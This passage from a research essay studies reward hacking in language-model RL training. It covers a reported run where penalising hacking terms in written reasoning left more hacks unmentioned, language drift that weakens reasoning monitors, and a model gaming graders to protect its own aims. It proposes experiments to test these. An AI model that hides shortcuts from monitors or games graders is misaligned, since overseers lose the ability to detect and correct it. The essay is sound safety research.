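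Ties between behaviours that produce the same answer offer one explanation. If a coding prompt forbids special-casing the tests, a model that does so anyway gets the reward by disobeying. If the prompt allows it, following instructions and exploiting the grader produce the same answer, so the update can strengthen the model's existing habit of following instructions, which does less harm elsewhere. Each answer gets the same score in both cases, so the difference lies in which other behaviours the reward reinforces.

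Designers can therefore influence the learner through the training instructions as well as the reward. A bilevel model could include these instructions in x, but it would still need a theory of how behaviour under them carries over to different instructions.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers read these steps for signs of reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes what happened at Google when a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to that reasoning. The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. They are for a small training run that was not part of any production model.

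During the run, the use of hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61%, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline.

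If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the features that indicate them, 100 hacks would become 126. Undisclosed hacks would rise from about 11 to 46, while disclosed ones would fall only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop in terminology is a poor measure of how much hacking a monitor would have missed or caught.

The direction of the change fits a best response to the reward that the run used. If a disclosed hack earns the same as an undisclosed one minus a penalty c, the best response multiplies the ratio of undisclosed to disclosed hacks by exp(c/β). That ratio rose from 0.126 to 0.572, a factor of 4.5, which a best response would produce if c = 1.5β. Without a KL penalty, the best response would contain no disclosed hacks, but 63.6% of hacks were still disclosed.

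However, c and β are unknown, so this fit does not show that training reached the best response. A few policy-gradient steps would also change the ratio in the same direction. The result contradicts only the assumption that the learner's objective was the one the designers intended. It is weak evidence about the model's aims, because training could make silent hacks more common by reinforcing them whenever they came up, even if the model had no aim to conceal anything.

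Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, shows that a model's written reasoning can change even when training does not penalize that reasoning. RLVR scores the final answer, so different wordings of the reasoning can earn the same reward. Koller proves that this training lets the language of the reasoning drift without limit, while supervised training on examples does not. In experiments, the drift appeared when models learned reasoning tasks they could not already do. Koller also proves that constraining the drift constrains the expected reward, and concludes that making reasoning easier to monitor may reduce the performance of the most advanced models.

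Drift of this kind is also compatible with best response. When only the answer is rewarded, different ways of reasoning can earn the same reward, but a penalty on the wording of the reasoning favors hiding shortcuts. The comparison run at Google, a single small one, suggests that mentions of hacking can persist through training without such a penalty. The wording is also an imperfect record of how a model reached its answer, as Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) had already warned.

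A model with aims of its own might also give the answers the grader rewards so that training doesn't change those aims.

### What would settle the dispute

Turner and Christiano disagree about what training produces, so the best test would vary the training and keep the starting model fixed. Researchers could take an open checkpoint from before RLVR and train copies on the same tasks, with graders that reward the wrong answer on 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of prompts. They would measure how each copy responds to beliefs about graders at several points during training, and repeat every run with different random seeds. Extra runs with random rewards would show how much of any change comes from the updates themselves.

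If reward shapes behaviour without becoming a goal, copies trained with faulty graders should learn the particular shortcuts those graders rewarded, and respond little to a new grader that rewards different behaviour. If training selects for pursuing reward, their response to the new grader should grow with longer training and carry over to unfamiliar tasks. In the two-rule example, progress depends only on e multiplied by the number of updates, so a run with conflicts on 1% of prompts should look like a run a tenth as long with conflicts on 10%.

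Researchers could also measure the selection directly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for calculating which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several models and training pipelines. Researchers could apply it to reasoning about the grader. The policy gradient makes answers that score above the policy's average more likely, so in the simplest case a trait spreads if answers that show it score above that average. If answers that involve reasoning about the grader have no such advantage in a training run, Christiano's argument has little support in that run.

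To match Turner's definition, the final test would have to offer the trained model a choice between finishing a task without reward and getting the reward without finishing the task. The choice should come up in many kinds of task, including some unlike anything in training, because a model that takes the reward only in coding tasks might have learned a coding habit. Researchers could repeat the experiment on a model whose pretraining data contained no text about reward training. If only the ordinary model took the reward, the tendency would depend on its pretraining text as well as on the reward it received.
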